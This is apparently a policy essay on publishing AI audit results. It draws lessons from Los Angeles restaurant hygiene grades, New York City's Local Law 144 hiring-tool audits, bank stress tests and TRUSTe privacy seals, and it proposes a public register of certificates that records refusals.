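Publication should work well for restaurant hygiene grades, because the result is a single letter, customers see it at the door, and there is usually another restaurant nearby. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in January 1998. In 2003 Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers paid attention to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness had fallen by about 20%. They concluded that the cards had caused restaurants to improve their hygiene.

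To estimate the effect on illness, they used hospital records from 1995 to 1999 and two comparison groups, the rest of California and patients with other digestive disorders. In simplified form, the calculation is:

effect = [(*F*ᴸ after − *F*ᴸ before) − (*F*ᶜ after − *F*ᶜ before)] − [(*D*ᴸ after − *D*ᴸ before) − (*D*ᶜ after − *D*ᶜ before)]

*F* is the average logarithm of admissions for food-related illness, *D* is the same measure for other digestive disorders, L is Los Angeles and C is the rest of California. The first bracket removes changes that affected the whole state. The second removes changes in Los Angeles that affected digestive illness in general, such as a different admissions policy at its hospitals. The remainder should be the effect of the grades. The estimates were −0.22 where grade cards were compulsory and −0.21 where they were voluntary. Since e^−0.22 is about 0.80, admissions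 for food-related illness fell by roughly a fifth.

The method works only if food-related illness would have followed the same course in Los Angeles as elsewhere without the grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that it would not have. They had planned a randomised trial of hygiene grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, but found that hospital admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. That made them wonder why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

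They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added figures on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that Southern California had had one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks, which peaked around 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling for several years before grade cards were introduced. The original data began in 1995, after the peak, so they didn't show the outbreak, and its decline looked like an effect of the cards.

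Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to other counties in Southern California, where restaurant grading had not changed, and found nearly the same effect. They also found that the original statistical model had left out a term that the two-way comparison requires. When they added the term and used a better comparison group, the effect disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* responded by adding just two more years of data from before grading began, and the evidence for an effect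 disappeared again. It also pointed out that if the effect had spread to other counties, those counties would have been a poor comparison group in the original study as well.

Ho and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the fall in counties without new grades. For a spillover to explain that fall, it would have had to be almost as strong as the effect of the cards themselves. Ho and colleagues did not prove that hygiene grades never prevent illness, and they did not re-examine the findings about scores and customers.

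Higher scores alone are weak evidence of safer food. A restaurant's score can rise because its kitchen is cleaner, or because the inspector has become more generous now that a bad grade might ruin the owner. Hospital admissions would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. Ho had found earlier that inspectors in New York differed so much that the city's grades were unreliable. AI audits have the same weakness and no hospital records to compare with, so if published results improve from year to year, somebody other than the auditors should check whether incidents have become rarer.

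No one re-examined the 20% figure for sixteen years. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after 2003, and officials or commentators cited the figure in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Hiring audits in New York

New York City requires some AI audits to be published. Since July 2023, under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have those tools audited for bias every year, post the results on their websites, and tell applicants about the tools.

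The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it posts the number.

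For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and each employer decides whether its tool counts. The rules cover software that largely replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit, depending on how much weight each said it gave to the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

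The term "null compliance" describes a situation in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit was legally required. This makes enforcement very difficult and prevents anyone from calculating what share of employers obey the law.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

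Money may explain some of this. The researchers put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. A lawyer could reasonably advise an employer to keep the audit private and risk the fine. Developers in Illinois will face a similar choice, because the attorney general can also seek a penalty if a company has broken its own framework, and the published audit may contain the proof.

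A longer search also found few published audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of hours of searching had turned up 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% used software to track applicants. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a copy. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which could have hidden ratios below 0.8.

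New York City kept no central collection of audits and relied on complaints to find violations, though applicants could hardly complain about a tool they did not know about. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

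Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools in response to the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. This may have protected applicants from biased software, but it may also have returned them to biased recruiters, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

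Illinois has avoided some of New York's mistakes. Whether a developer needs an audit depends on its computing power and revenue, which are harder to reinterpret than New York's criterion of how much weight a score carries in a hiring decision. From 2027 the state must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Once audits begin, a journalist can use the list to see whose audit report is missing.

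### Bank stress tests

Bank supervisors have argued about publication for longer than AI regulators. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, a review of economic theory and evidence, Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra describe four costs:

- Banks lend to each other partly because nobody knows which of them will run short of money. If everyone learns which banks are weak, those banks may be unable to borrow when they need to.
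- Managers may choose investments that look good in the test instead of ones that make the bank safer.
- Investors may overreact to a published result, because each expects the others to withdraw their money.
- Traders who can read the result may do less research of their own, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

They still conclude that publication is beneficial overall, because it helps to keep the financial system stable.

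The second drawback carries over directly to AI, where developers can train a model to pass a known test. The fourth has a plausible equivalent, since outside researchers might stop looking for weaknesses in a system that has officially passed. The first and third matter less. A bank can fail because its depositors believe it will, but an AI model doesn't become more dangerous because customers leave its developer after a bad audit. Publishing AI audit results also creates a risk that is mostly absent for banks, because a criminal can use a published jailbreak within minutes.

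Two bank stress tests also show that the value of publishing results depends on how strict the test is and whether a remedy is ready. In May 2009 American supervisors named ten large banks, out of 19 tested, that together needed about $75 billion in extra capital. The government had promised to supply the money if investors would not. In July 2010 European supervisors published results for 91 banks, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The European results were detailed, but the test had been too mild. The American example suggests that an AI developer should publish a serious weakness together with the repair or restriction that deals with it.

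### Seals on websites

The security argument against publishing a certificate is weak, because a certificate is much shorter than an audit report and contains almost nothing an attacker could use. The risk of publishing one is that people will trust it too much.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites. He judged their trustworthiness by ratings from SiteAdvisor, which checked whether sites sent spam or distributed unwanted software. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

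Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too lax to keep them out. A well-known shop does not need a seal to look respectable. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more carefully, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The comparison is imperfect because TRUSTe mainly examined privacy practices, and a site could follow its privacy policy and still distribute unwanted software. But visitors could easily have taken the seal for a general endorsement.

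In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of failing, in more than 1,000 cases, to carry out the yearly checks it had promised on companies that displayed its seal. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The companies had kept their seals, and visitors to their websites had no way to know that a check had been missed.

The absence of a seal can be just as hard to interpret. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to publish their hygiene grades. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants published a grade online after only 58% of later inspections. Restaurants with worse grades were generally less likely to publish them. Among those with an A, however, the better ones published less often, perhaps because they felt no need to prove their quality. In a voluntary scheme for AI systems, a missing certificate could mean that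 the developer failed, never applied, or thought its reputation was enough.

### What a public register adds

A public register is a list of certificates kept by somebody other than the companies that hold them. The shoe shop could leave a picture of its certificate on its website long after it had lapsed, but the auditor could mark the certificate in the register as expired or under review. A customer could also use the register to check that the certificate was genuine, since anyone can copy a picture.

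Expired certificates should remain in the register. New York's employers overwrote their old audits, so researchers could not easily follow a tool from one year to the next. If expired entries stay visible, a buyer who sees three renewals followed by a gap can ask the company why it stopped. An expired entry is not evidence of danger, since a small company may have decided that renewal was too expensive.

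When a certificate is suspended, the public entry would need to give only a broad reason, such as "safeguard under repair" or "documents overdue", with the details to follow after the fix. Publishing the exact reason sooner could direct attackers to an unrepaired weakness, while giving no reason could lead readers to mistake a late form for a serious flaw.

Refusals are the most valuable entries because they show when a company has tried several auditors until one granted a certificate. Suppose half of the systems that apply are sound and half are weak, and that a sound system passes an audit 90% of the time and a weak one 20%. If each system is audited once, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, of the certified systems are weak.

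Suppose that a company can try up to five auditors and keep its failures secret. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a weak system has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of passing at least once, and nearly every sound system passes. The share of weak systems among those with a certificate rises to about 40%, even though the auditors are as careful as before. A buyer who could see four refusals before the pass would conclude that the system was almost certainly weak, unless the company had repaired it in between. The register therefore has to record which version each auditor examined.

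The main objection to publishing refusals is that it would deter companies from applying. This is a serious problem in a voluntary scheme, because a cautious developer that asks for an early audit could look worse than one that never asked. To reduce it, the register could leave out applications withdrawn before testing begins and show a later pass next to the refusal. Where the law requires a certificate, companies have to apply anyway, so the objection mostly disappears.

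European law requires refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates to be made public for medical devices, but not for AI systems. Under Article 45 of the AI Act, a notified body must report them to the authority that supervises it and to other notified bodies. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier, but it doesn't help buyers. For medical devices, notified bodies must enter them in an electronic system that anyone can consult, including a hospital choosing a scanner.

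Illinois could create a basic register at little cost. Its emergency management agency must publish a list of large developers and will receive a redacted copy of every audit report. It could publish each report beside the developer's name on that list and keep older reports available when new ones arrive.
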